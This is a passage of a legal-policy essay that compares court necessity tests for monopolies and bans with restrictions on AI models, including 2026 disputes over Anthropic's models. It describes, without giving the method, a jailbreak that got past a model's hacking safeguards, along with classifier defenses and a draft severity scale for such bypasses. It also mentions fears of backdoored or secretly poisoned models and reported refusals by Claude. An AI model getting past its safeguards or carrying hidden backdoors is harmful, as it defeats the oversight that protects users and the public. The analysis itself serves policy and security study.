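Exclusive control of an AI capability would be the most extreme form of closed entry. The government would have to show that security standards open to every applicant would very probably fail, but it might not have to show that a catastrophe was probable. The German court later described the danger of addiction to sports betting as "highly probable" even though most people who bet come to no harm. By analogy, reliable tests showing that a model gives its users a dangerous ability might be enough, even if few users would misuse it. It is unclear how judges would apply "highly probable" to a very rare disaster.

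German judges have accepted some monopolies and closed markets. *Lochner Abroad* (Currie 2008) lists cases from the decades after the pharmacy judgment. The court struck down a rule that allowed new taxi licences only in cases of special need, but it upheld a state monopoly on employment agencies. It also upheld a ban on building or expanding flour mills, stressing that the ban was a temporary response to a serious glut. The court upheld a state monopoly on building insurance because it decided that the freedom to choose an occupation did not apply to public insurance, so that case is a poor precedent for the necessity test.

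The European Court of Justice has upheld one German pharmacy rule and rejected another. In *Apothekerkammer des Saarlandes and Others v Saarland* (2009), it let Germany reserve pharmacy ownership for pharmacists, because owners without their training and professional independence might put public health at risk. This rule was less restrictive than Bavaria's old limit, since anyone who qualified as a pharmacist could own a pharmacy. In 2016 the court rejected fixed prices for prescription medicines. Germany had argued that price competition would drive some pharmacies out of business, but according to Scottish Legal News' *ECJ*, no evidence showed that patients would lose essential services.

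### Bavaria's sports-betting monopoly

Bavaria allowed only the state to run fixed-odds betting on sport, in which the organiser promises winners a set multiple of their stake. Anyone else who offered such bets risked up to two years in prison. In 1997 a Munich bookmaker licensed for horse racing asked the city for permission to arrange bets on other sports with companies elsewhere in the EU, and the city refused.

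She argued that private bookmakers had taken bets on horses under state supervision for many years without trouble, and that Bavaria mainly wanted the money. DW's *Sport Betting Stays in State Hands* (2006) put tax revenue from Germany's state betting at 500 million euros a year.

The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 28 March 2006* (2006) accepted that the legislature could expect sports betting to carry a fairly considerable risk of addiction and could act to prevent it, particularly among the young, although the evidence of danger was modest. The World Health Organization recognised pathological gambling as a disorder, but most people with a gambling problem played slot machines, and casino games came second. Early studies suggested that sports betting was less addictive than casino games, and most customers probably bet just for entertainment.

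The judges then considered licensing private bookmakers as a milder alternative. They thought licence conditions and inspections could in principle protect consumers and children and deal with crime. Addiction was a stronger reason for a monopoly, because competition would greatly expand betting. The legislature was entitled to assume that a state operator committed to fighting addiction would control the danger better than inspectors watching private firms. The state did not have to try licensing first, and a challenger could defeat that assumption only by showing, from known facts and experience, that a less burdensome measure promised to work equally well.

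A lack of experience with fixed-odds betting had helped Bavaria in the lower courts. The Federal Administrative Court ruled against the bookmaker in 2001, reasoning that this kind of betting was new in Germany and that nobody had good grounds to believe licensing would control it as well as a monopoly would. It distinguished betting from casinos, which private companies had run successfully for many years. But it also said the legislature would have to reconsider the monopoly after gathering more experience, including from countries with private bookmakers. The first government to impose exclusive control on an AI capability could also rely on a lack of experience, but its case would become weaker if other countries then licensed several laboratories without serious leaks.

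The betting monopoly passed the suitability and necessity tests but failed the test of proportionality in the strict sense because of how the state ran it. An official document introducing Oddset, the state's betting brand, described a campaign aimed at people between 18 and 40 that "constantly stimulates the desire to join in the betting". Customers could bet at newsagents and tobacconists all over Bavaria, online and by text message. Addiction prevention consisted mostly of leaflets and an inconspicuous link on a website.

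The judges blamed the legislation as well as the lottery administration. The Act said almost nothing about how the state should design or sell its bets, and it did not create a neutral supervisor to stop the state from putting revenue ahead of public health. Revenue could not justify the monopoly. Keeping private firms from profiting was not a legitimate aim in itself either, because the freedom to choose an occupation exists partly so that people can earn a living.

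The court gave the legislature until the end of 2007 to choose between licensing private bookmakers and running a monopoly that really fought addiction. A reformed monopoly would have to limit its advertising to information, offer gamblers more help than leaflets, and answer to supervisors with no stake in the revenue. *Dispute over Advertising for Private Betting Services Still Not Resolved* (Weißenborn, 2006) reports that the court soon reached the same conclusion about the monopolies in Baden-Württemberg and North Rhine-Westphalia.

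On this reasoning, exclusive control of an AI capability could be unlawful even if the evidence of danger were excellent. For example, a state might give one laboratory sole control of a powerful hacking model to prevent attacks, then let the laboratory sell access to any government that could pay. The law granting control would need to limit how the laboratory could use the model and assign supervision to people who did not benefit from the sales.

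### EU gambling monopolies and the consistency requirement

Betting shops in Hesse and Baden-Württemberg challenged the same kind of monopoly under EU law, which protects the freedom to provide services across borders. They took bets for companies licensed in Austria, Britain, Malta and Gibraltar. Two German courts asked the European Court of Justice for guidance, and its judgment in *Markus Stoß* (2010) deals with several objections that opponents of an AI monopoly would probably raise.

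One objection was that the German states had not studied the dangers of betting, or the alternatives, before they created the monopoly. The judges replied that a state must give the court all the evidence it needs to check proportionality, but that the evidence does not have to predate the law. This is more lenient than the Pfizer judgment on animal antibiotics, which required a scientific assessment first. But a government that has already created a monopoly has a reason to look for evidence that supports it. Some of the betting shops cited press reports that a 2009 study of betting addiction, commissioned by the German states, appeared to involve manipulation. The EU judges did not investigate, because national courts decide questions of fact. A government that tested an AI model only after restricting it should expect similar suspicion, and could reduce it by letting independent laboratories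 repeat the tests.

The betting shops also argued that Germany could license and supervise private firms instead. The judges accepted that a state may reasonably prefer a monopoly because it can influence an operator it controls both directly and through ordinary regulation. But they held that only the aim of a particularly high level of consumer protection could justify such a restrictive measure. The law must also ensure that the monopoly holder plans the amount and type of gambling it offers to suit that aim, and the authorities must control it strictly.

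Gamblers could easily reach foreign betting sites, but the judges held that a monopoly was not unlawful merely because it was hard to enforce online. A government could make the same argument for restricting AI models even if people can download foreign open-weight ones. The comparison is weaker for catastrophic risks, because a betting monopoly still protects most people if a minority use foreign sites, whereas one copy of a sufficiently dangerous model might be enough for an attack that kills thousands.

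The German states had most trouble with consistency, the requirement that a state really pursue the aim it gives for a restriction. They were allowed to have different rules for different games, so letting private companies run slot machines and casinos was not inconsistent in itself. However, the German courts had found that the monopoly was advertising its lotteries heavily to raise money, and that the authorities were encouraging or tolerating the growth of casino games and slot machines, which were more addictive than sports betting. The EU judges said that a national court could conclude from these findings that the monopoly was no longer suitable for fighting addiction.

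The European Court of Justice ruled the same day in *Carmen Media*, in which a Gibraltar betting company wanted to offer its services in Schleswig-Holstein. According to the Court's press release on both cases, *The public monopoly of the organisation of sporting bets and lotteries* (2010), Germany was not fighting the dangers of gambling "in a consistent and systematic manner".

American judges look for a similar problem when they ask whether a law is underinclusive, but the EU test covers more of a government's policy. Suppose a state allowed only one agency to hold models that can break into computer networks, but subsidised companies that published coding models just as capable of breaking in. The subsidies would undermine the state's claim that it was trying to prevent attacks.

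A court may also end an inconsistent monopoly abruptly. Germany's constitutional court had let Bavaria's betting monopoly continue for 21 months while the legislature changed the law. In *Winner Wetten*, however, the European Court of Justice held that a betting monopoly which breached EU law through such inconsistency could not stay in force for a transitional period. If a court ended exclusive control of an AI capability on the same terms, other developers might be free to use it before any licensing system existed. A prudent government would prepare that system in advance, even if it expected to win in court.

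Two judgments in 2011 explained what judges should look for in a monopoly holder's conduct. One of them, *Zeturf*, concerned the French operator PMU, which had a monopoly on betting on horse races away from the racecourse. The EU judges told the French court to check whether the authorities had really sought a particularly high level of protection, whether PMU's advertising and growth were compatible with that aim, and whether the state kept PMU under strict control.

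*Dickinger and Ömer* arose from Austria's prosecution of two men involved in online gambling, which Austria allowed only one operator to offer. The judges distinguished a restrained commercial policy, which attracts existing gamblers to the legal operator, from one that tries to enlarge the whole market. Austria could justify expansion only if crime or addiction was a real problem and more legal gambling could help solve it. The holder of an AI monopoly that wanted to offer its model to more customers could make a similar argument if people were already using dangerous illegal copies, but it would need evidence that those people would switch to the legal model.

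### Maine's ban on imported baitfish

In *Maine v. Taylor* (1986), the US Supreme Court upheld Maine's ban on importing live baitfish because nobody had a workable way to inspect the fish. Federal prosecutors had charged Robert Taylor, a Maine bait dealer, after he ordered 158,000 golden shiners from outside the state. Taylor argued that the ban discriminated against trade from other states, which the Constitution generally forbids. To justify the ban, Maine had to show that it served a legitimate purpose that no available, non-discriminatory measure could serve as well.

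Three scientists testified for the prosecution that baitfish from other states carried parasites that were not common in Maine's wild fish. Other species might also arrive by accident in the same shipments and eat native fish or compete with them for food. Inspectors could not detect these species because the fish were so small and the shipments so large. Scientists had developed standard procedures for checking salmon and trout for parasites, but none existed for baitfish.

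Taylor's own expert thought scientists could develop a suitable sampling method. The Court held that an "abstract possibility" of developing one did not make it an available alternative. It also said Maine could guard against environmental risks that scientists did not fully understand, even if those risks might turn out to be negligible. Eight of the nine justices voted to uphold the ban. Justice Stevens dissented, noting that no other state had such a ban and that golden shiners were already thriving in Maine, where local dealers sold them. He thought uncertainty about the dangers and the alternatives should count against the state.

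Maine v. Taylor is the most useful of these precedents for a government that wants to restrict AI. Developers may say that better safeguards or inspection methods will soon make exclusive control unnecessary, and the government could answer that a court must judge the methods that exist now. That argument works only until the better methods exist. Maine allowed imports of salmon and trout that passed inspection, and its baitfish ban would have been much harder to defend once an equally good test for baitfish existed.

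The same argument can also count against allowing a single holder. If nobody can reliably tell whether a model's safeguards work, that includes the sole holder's safeguards. The government would have to give some other reason why the holder was safer, such as keeping the model in a building with no internet connection, and explain why other developers could not do the same. Maine faced no comparable question because it banned the imported fish for every dealer.

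### The hydrogen bomb article

In March 1979 the US government asked a federal court in Wisconsin to stop *The Progressive*, a political magazine, from publishing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. The author, Howard Morland, had no security clearance and had worked out the design from public sources and interviews. In *United States v. Progressive*, the government relied on the Atomic Energy Act and sworn statements from senior officials and scientists. The magazine replied that the information was already public.

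Judge Robert Warren thought the article could help a medium-sized country develop a hydrogen bomb faster, though he did not think it would let anyone build one at home. He reasoned that wrongly silencing the magazine would seriously infringe the freedom of the press, but wrongly allowing publication could contribute to a nuclear war. As a milder measure, he suggested that a panel of mediators try to settle the dispute, but the magazine refused. He then prohibited publication of the technical material, which he did not think the public needed to debate nuclear policy.

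In September a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed a letter from Charles Hansen, an amateur researcher, that contained much of the same information. The government dropped the case the next day, before an appeals court had ruled, and *The Progressive* published the article in its November issue.

The order delayed the article by about six months. Once the newspaper had printed the letter, the order could no longer keep the information secret, however serious the danger. A law that protects a secret can therefore become unsuitable in a single day, whereas a gambling monopoly can still serve its purpose despite some illegal competition. A leak could end exclusive control of model weights just as quickly.

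Even after publication, building a bomb still required nuclear material and an advanced weapons programme. An attacker with a leaked biology model would likewise still have laboratory work to do, whereas one with a leaked hacking model might need little more than a computer. After a biology model leaked, a government would have a stronger case for controlling biological materials than for continuing to restrict the model.

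### Conditions that recur

A handful of famous cases can show the reasons judges gave for upholding monopolies and bans, but not how often courts uphold them. The cases leave out restrictions that nobody challenged and those that governments withdrew before a judgment. They also provide little evidence of whether the restrictions worked. The judges who upheld Maine's ban did not measure its effect on parasites, and the German judges who thought a monopoly could control addiction had no comparison of addiction rates with and without one.

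Governments persuaded courts more easily when they described precisely how the harm would happen, even if their evidence of danger was incomplete. In Maine, scientists named the parasites and explained how they would arrive. Bavaria's argument about pharmacies depended on a longer chain of predictions: competition would reduce pharmacists' incomes, which would make them careless, which would harm patients. General Comment 34 requires similar precision from states that restrict expression.

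Judges considering milder measures often gave weight to evidence from elsewhere. Switzerland's experience with pharmacies counted against Bavaria, and the good record of private casinos could have counted against its betting monopoly if the games had been more alike. Maine had a specific reason why inspection would not work for baitfish, even though it worked for salmon. A government defending exclusive control would need an equally specific reason why licensing several AI developers would not work, particularly if similar licensing already worked for laboratories handling dangerous pathogens.

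A monopoly must meet conditions that do not apply to a ban, because someone still holds the dangerous thing. In the betting cases, judges examined the holder's finances, advertising and supervisors. German judges have also considered who can use a service when the state is practically its only provider. Currie describes rulings in which the Constitutional Court held that universities with unused capacity could not reject applicants who met minimum standards, even if their grades were relatively poor. The judges even reviewed teaching loads to see whether there was room for more students. Researchers could use this reasoning to ask for supervised time on a sole holder's model. Their claim would be weaker than the students', because many professions require a degree and a university place does not give anyone access to a weapon.

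### Where the comparison with AI is weak

Gambling does most of its harm in small, frequent and measurable amounts. Researchers can count people with gambling problems and find out which games they play, and a legislature can change the rules if the number rises. A court can more easily let the legislature rely on a prediction when later evidence can correct it. A catastrophe caused by AI might happen once or never. Twenty years without one would not show whether exclusive control had prevented it, whether licensing would have worked as well, or whether the danger had always been small.

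Maine's ban is a closer comparison, because parasites that spread through wild fish may be impossible to remove, so waiting for more evidence could leave it too late to act. But a mistaken ban would have done little harm in Maine, where anglers could still buy local bait. Wrongly excluding every other developer from an AI capability could do far more harm.

EU judges also gave governments extra latitude over gambling because countries differ in their moral, religious and cultural views of it. Few people would object if a state reduced gambling. An AI capability can have large benefits as well as dangers, so judges would have less reason to let a government restrict it on moral grounds alone.

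A betting monopoly's conduct is also easy to observe. Judges could learn how Bavaria sold bets from its advertisements, its website and the shops that took the bets. A secure AI laboratory would have to keep much of its work secret, so a court could not tell from the outside whether the monopoly holder was using a model to repair hospital networks or to spy on journalists. To apply the consistency requirement, judges would need tamper-proof records of how the holder used the model, and inspectors with clearance to read them.

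## The 2026 disputes over access to Anthropic's models

In June 2026 the United States government restricted access to two of Anthropic's AI models for 18 days, so the four questions can now be applied to a real AI control. Earlier that year the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, had excluded Anthropic from its supply chain. Two courts reviewed that exclusion under statutes that contain their own necessity test.

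### The June export order

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that both run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of trusted organisations for defending computer systems. Anthropic described Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than every other model and all but the most skilled human experts.

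On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreign national access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5. The requirement took effect immediately, applied inside the United States as well as abroad, and covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available. On 26 June Commerce exempted "certain trusted partners" and Anthropic's foreign employees from the requirement for Mythos 5. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 the next day.

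The government did not publish the order. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies two legal grounds for it. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export regulation also lets Commerce tell a particular company that it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that its products will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

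The reported reason was a "jailbreak", a prompting method that bypasses a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had used one to make Fable 5 look for flaws in software. According to press reports summarised by Mayer Brown, a US company warned senior officials that the method gave access to the model's unrestricted hacking abilities. If that was true, the danger was serious, because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share a model and a complete bypass would have given the public roughly the capabilities Anthropic had meant for a few vetted defenders.

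Anthropic disputed both the evidence and the procedure. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, issued on the day of the order, Anthropic said that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of one narrow bypass. It warned that applying the same standard to every developer would essentially stop all new releases of leading models. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, through a statutory process "grounded in technical facts".

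### Objections to the order's scope

Commerce had often sent companies private letters requiring licences, mostly for selling chips and chip-making equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of Anthropic's letter unprecedented, because it covered every foreign national in the world. Just Security also found it unclear why Commerce had singled out Anthropic. Some people suspected a connection with the company's dispute with the Pentagon, and Commerce could have answered them by publishing what the threat was and what Anthropic had to do to remove it.

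Mayer Brown questions whether Commerce had the power at all. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department said that using software over the internet is not an export if the user never receives the code or the technology. A bill before Congress would give Commerce authority over remote access, which suggests its sponsors thought the department lacked it. The firm accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials a factual basis for fearing misuse by foreign intelligence services, but it found no precedent for using that fear to restrict people from every country.

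The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that fought the encryption export rules in the 1990s, objected on grounds close to the necessity test, arguing that AI rules should be "no more burdensome than necessary to protect the public". Other developers' models with similar hacking abilities faced only voluntary government testing before release. EFF also cited an open letter from security experts, who complained that the order kept the best tools from people trying to fix software flaws before attackers found them.

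EFF's claim that nothing about Mythos was uniquely dangerous is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's description of the model. The complaint of unequal treatment is stronger, though on 26 June another developer limited the launch of its new models to a small group of trusted partners at the government's request. This shows that the government had some concern about other developers' models, and that officials could sometimes get what they wanted by asking.

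Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, asked a court to cancel the order, arguing in part that it exceeded the government's statutory powers. The case was still pending when Commerce lifted the controls. Courts usually dismiss a challenge to a measure that has ended, unless the government could well repeat it, so the suit may never produce a ruling on whether the order was lawful.

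### Evidence about the bypass

Anthropic tested whether the bypass gave attackers anything new. The Amazon report described several software flaws that Fable 5 had identified, and one case in which the model wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic found that many less capable models, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested, even the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

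This is evidence about marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what people can already do with other tools. It is good evidence about the flaws in the report, because anyone with access to the other models could repeat the comparison, but it cannot show what else the same technique might have uncovered. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, so a court would want a government laboratory to repeat the comparison.

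Before release, government bodies in the United States and Britain, private firms and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours in total trying to defeat Fable 5's safeguards. None found a "universal" bypass, which would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities at once, though Anthropic expected that someone would eventually find one. The government could reasonably have worried that the Amazon method was a first step towards such a bypass, but it would have needed some technical reason to think so.

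While the order was in force, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks what users ask and what the model produces. It blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases and sends the request to Opus 4.8 instead. The figure applies to one technique, so it is little evidence of how well the classifier stops bypasses that nobody has yet reported. Because Opus 4.8 could find the same flaws when Anthropic tested it, the classifier may have removed very little danger in this instance.

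Anthropic says the filter also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. The company had already set Fable 5's filters to stop many requests that were probably innocent, so that they would miss fewer dangerous ones. It gave no figure for the additional mistakes, so nobody can say how many programmers the filter inconveniences for each dangerous request it stops.

### The order under the four questions

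The aim was legitimate under any of the tests. Governments may try to keep hacking tools away from hostile intelligence services.

Whether the order was suitable depends on which danger it addressed. If officials wanted to stop foreign attackers from finding the flaws described in the Amazon report, the order achieved almost nothing, since a Chinese model could find them too. If they feared that someone would soon unlock everything Mythos 5 could do, cutting off access would have helped. The European judges who reviewed the data retention directive required only that a measure contribute something to its aim, and the order would probably meet that standard. An American court applying strict scrutiny would ask why equally capable models remained available.

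The order would have been hardest to justify under the necessity test. Commerce could have shown Anthropic the evidence and given it a few days to build a filter. It could also have asked the company to suspend Fable 5's work on software security while keeping the model available for other uses. The exemption of 26 June was a form of vetted access, and nothing obvious prevented Commerce from including it on the first day, since Anthropic had already chosen the partners for Mythos 5. Even a short delay before the order took effect might have let Anthropic look for a way to separate foreign users from American ones.

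Commerce has a fair answer for the first few days. The new filter did not exist on 12 June, and the Supreme Court held in the baitfish case that a method somebody might develop later is not an available alternative. A bypass could also spread quickly once people knew of it. That answer weakened as testing went on, and it fails from the day officials had both a working filter and Anthropic's comparison with other models.

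The suspension harmed many people, but only briefly. Anthropic said Fable 5 was deployed to hundreds of millions of people. All of them lost access to it, though they could still use older models. Organisations defending critical infrastructure went without Mythos 5 for two weeks, which may have left some flaws unfixed for longer. On Alexy's scale, a suspension of this length might count as a moderate interference, which plausible evidence of a serious danger would justify. The government never published enough to show whether its evidence was that strong.

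### A severity scale for bypasses

Developers and officials had no agreed way to describe how bad a bypass was, which made the June dispute harder to settle. Anthropic drafted a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), where CJS stands for Cyber Jailbreak Severity. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers score a bypass on four points:

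- capability gain, or how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, including other AI models
- breadth, or how many different targets and kinds of attack it works on
- ease of weaponisation, or how little effort it takes to turn the technique into a working attack
- discoverability, or how easily an attacker could learn the technique.

The scores add up to a provisional level. Reviewers may raise it, for example if the developer has no quick way to fix the problem, but may not lower it. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the bypass is CJS-0. The bypass that led to the June order would apparently be CJS-0 if, as Anthropic found, weaker models could do the same things.

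Anthropic illustrates the method with Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A bypass that led a model to discover the flaw would have scored highly then, assuming no other tool could find it, but would score zero today because every security scanner detects it.

That moving baseline suits the necessity test, because restricting one model achieves little when attackers have easy substitutes. But it could also hide a growing danger. If five companies each release a model slightly more capable than the last, each company can truthfully say that it added little to what was already available, even though the fifth model may be much more dangerous than anything available before the first. A regulator would therefore need to track absolute capability as well as how much each model adds to it.

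The scale is also limited as evidence because companies that sell AI models or access to them drafted it, and its scores depend on expert judgment. It rates a way around safeguards, not the danger of the underlying model, and it does not estimate how many people would attack or how much damage they would do. Still, if the parties had agreed on it before June, Commerce could have stated a score for the Amazon bypass and Anthropic could have contested that score point by point. A statute could also set the level at which officials may suspend a model.

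### The Pentagon's exclusion of Claude

The Pentagon complained that Anthropic restricted its models too much, which was almost the opposite of Commerce's complaint. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for them prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system selects and attacks targets by itself. In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked for the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two.

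On 24 February 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise he would declare it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the supply chain risk designation on social media. He signed the formal papers on 3 March.

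Hegseth relied on two statutes. Section 3252 of Title 10 of the US Code concerns the Department's national security systems. Section 4713 of Title 41, which comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers federal agencies more generally. Under both, the official must first make two written findings: that national security makes it necessary to exclude the supplier, because doing so lowers the supply chain risk, and that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available".

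Congress thus wrote a necessity test into purchasing law. It is less strict than the least restrictive means test in strict scrutiny, because an official may reject an alternative that is not reasonably available. But the official must compare the alternatives before acting and put the conclusion in writing. Under section 3252, the Secretary must also send congressional committees a discussion of the less intrusive measures he considered and why he rejected them.

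Anthropic sued in a federal district court in California to challenge the use of section 3252. Only the D.C. Circuit may review decisions under section 4713, so the company had to bring a second case there.

### The California ruling

On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. According to her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the government's whole rationale was a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating the contract with Anthropic. The Department's own rules called for a risk assessment by a different official, the under secretary for intelligence.

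Hegseth had stated that less intrusive measures were not reasonably available, but Lin found only "boilerplate statements" to that effect. Neither the memorandum nor the rest of the record discussed any alternative, and the six identical letters to congressional committees left out the discussion that the statute required. Michael later declared in court that the Department had considered less intrusive measures, but he did not elaborate. Lin inferred that Hegseth had recited the words of the test without applying it.

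Lin saw an obvious alternative, which was for the Department to use its ordinary purchasing powers to stop buying Claude and remove it from its systems. Anthropic had repeatedly offered to help with the removal. Government lawyers replied that this would not stop Claude from reaching the Department through subcontractors. Lin pointed out that the memorandum had never mentioned that problem, and that ordinary purchasing rules already seemed to provide ways to exclude subcontractors.

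Testing was another possible safeguard. The memorandum warned of hidden biases and "backdoors" (secret ways into a system). The government did not rebut Anthropic's evidence that the company could not reach, alter or shut down a model once the Department had installed it. The Department and its contractors also tested each new model before use, and the record contained no explanation of why those tests would miss the danger. The government eventually argued that the real threat was a future version that Anthropic had secretly poisoned.

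Lin also found that the government's conduct did not fit its stated fear. The government had given Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a contract. By April the government was discussing how to use Mythos. European judges relied on similar inconsistencies in the gambling cases.

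She concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public, and had denied the company a fair chance to respond beforehand. She left the Department free to choose another supplier.

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who supported the government in the D.C. case, set out the Department's side in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026). He agreed that the government cannot end judicial review by invoking "national security". But he thought Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful uses of its product. A commander who relies on a model needs to know in advance that it will work. This need is a good reason to change suppliers, but it does not explain why the Department needed more than its ordinary purchasing powers to do so.

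### The D.C. Circuit ruling

The appeals court reached the opposite result on 25 September, by two votes to one. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Department had "ample support" for finding a risk. Restrictions that Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. A dispute over whether the contract allowed the use of Claude in an overseas military operation had also left the Department unsure whether the model would perform.

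Lin had interpreted some of the same events differently. Claude had refused some prompts at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention because the agency was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic had worked with the agency to fix the problem. An Anthropic executive had apparently questioned the use of Claude in the military operation, but the company's chief executive had told the Department that Anthropic had no objection.

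The two statutes also define risk differently. Section 3252 refers to an "adversary" who may sabotage or "subvert" a system, while Section 4713 refers to "any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" one. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from CCIA, a technology trade association critical of the ruling, explains that the majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something, with or without a bad motive. A supplier that openly limits what its product will do can fall within that definition.

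Judge Karen Henderson's dissent dealt entirely with this point. She read the statute as aimed at "nefarious actors" who use deception. She objected that, on the majority's reading, any contractor willing and able to enforce limits that the Department finds unreasonable immediately becomes a supply chain risk. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) similarly criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's statements pointed to a different kind of threat.

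Anthropic had pressed the necessity test at the hearing in May. Its lawyer argued that Hegseth had to look for less intrusive measures and could have declined to buy Claude instead, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). The judges also asked whether the Department had milder ways to end the relationship, according to Notice & Comment, a blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*.

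The majority still denied Anthropic's petitions. The opinion's opening summary of reasons covers the evidence of risk, the notice given to Anthropic and the motive for the exclusion, but does not name a milder measure or explain why one would have failed. Henderson's dissent does not address this either. The ruling is therefore better authority on what counts as a supply chain risk than on how officials should compare alternatives.

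The broad definition of risk also makes the necessity test easier to pass. The Department can reduce the danger of secret sabotage by testing each new version of Claude, but testing does not help if the danger is that Anthropic openly refuses certain uses. That danger remains for as long as the Department or its contractors depend on Claude, so removing Claude is almost the only effective measure. The parties could still argue about whether removal required a formal designation, which damages a company's reputation.

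The courts also disagreed on the constitutional claims. The D.C. Circuit held that the Department had excluded Anthropic for rejecting an essential contract term, not for its views on regulating AI, and had given the company prompt notice and a fair opportunity to contest the exclusion.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the court to reconsider. It argued that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The request was still pending in November, when Samuel Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably hear the case. Morse based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

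### Purchasing decisions and bans

Neither ruling decides whether a government may ban an AI capability. The Department was choosing what to use in its own systems, and a customer needs much less justification to stop using a product than a state needs to ban it for everyone else. Both statutes cover only risks to government systems, and they do not require officials to weigh the loss to the public, because the public can still use the product.

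Hegseth's announcement of 27 February had gone much further, barring every company that did business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic, even work unrelated to defence. Government lawyers conceded in California that no statute authorised this. The concession matters for exclusive control because the ban was the only part of the dispute meant to govern dealings between private companies.

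The June order was closer to a capability restriction because it took models away from private users. But Commerce acted under export law, and the statutory test about less intrusive measures did not apply to the two grounds it cited. The purchasing statutes required a written finding about alternatives from an official who excluded a supplier of military software, but imposed no equivalent duty on one who cut off hundreds of millions of people. Congress could attach the same requirement to any order that suspends an AI model.

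### Written reasons, timing and deference

A useful finding on milder measures would name each one and explain why it was rejected. In June, Commerce could have written that a filter would take two weeks to train, that a partial shutdown would leave the dangerous function exposed, and that Anthropic could not verify nationality. If any of these reasons were wrong, Anthropic could have answered them, but it could not effectively answer a letter that contained no specifics.

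When an agency gives its reasons affects how far a judge will trust them. Michael's memorandum was dated the first business day after Hegseth publicly ordered the designation, and Hegseth signed it a day later. The government cited a 2022 Supreme Court case in which an official had also known what result he wanted, but the agency in that case had spent six weeks reconsidering the question. The California district court thought the Pentagon had probably compiled its record to justify a decision it had already made.

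Some emergencies leave no time for a full study. Section 4713 lets an agency delay notice to the supplier when an urgent security interest requires immediate action, provided that it gives notice and a chance to respond as soon as practicable. An AI statute could similarly let a suspension begin at once but lapse unless officials published their evidence within, say, ten days. In June, such a rule would have forced Commerce to respond to Anthropic's tests of weaker models or let the order end sooner.

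The government can sometimes correct a failure to give reasons. In earlier cases about security designations, the D.C. Circuit found procedural errors and sent the decisions back for the government to correct, leaving the designations in force meanwhile. Lin refused to do that because she had also found substantive errors, including the government's treatment of Anthropic as a risk when it did not meet the definition. An agency with strong technical evidence might therefore be allowed to correct poor paperwork.

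Both courts accepted that judges owe the government deference on national security. Lin said that even "maximum deference" could not help the Department, because it had given no articulable basis for suspecting sabotage. The D.C. Circuit deferred to the government's prediction, which it thought past refusals and disputes supported. In April, it had declined to suspend the exclusion while the case continued, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military technology during a conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. A government defending exclusive control could not describe the harm that way, because exclusive control would also take the capability from every other developer, from researchers and from the security teams that use it to repair software.

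## Trials and capability tests as evidence of danger

Anthropic was making an argument about marginal risk when it compared Fable 5 with weaker models in the June dispute. A court would ask about marginal risk because restricting a model cannot remove more danger than the model adds.

### The baseline for marginal risk

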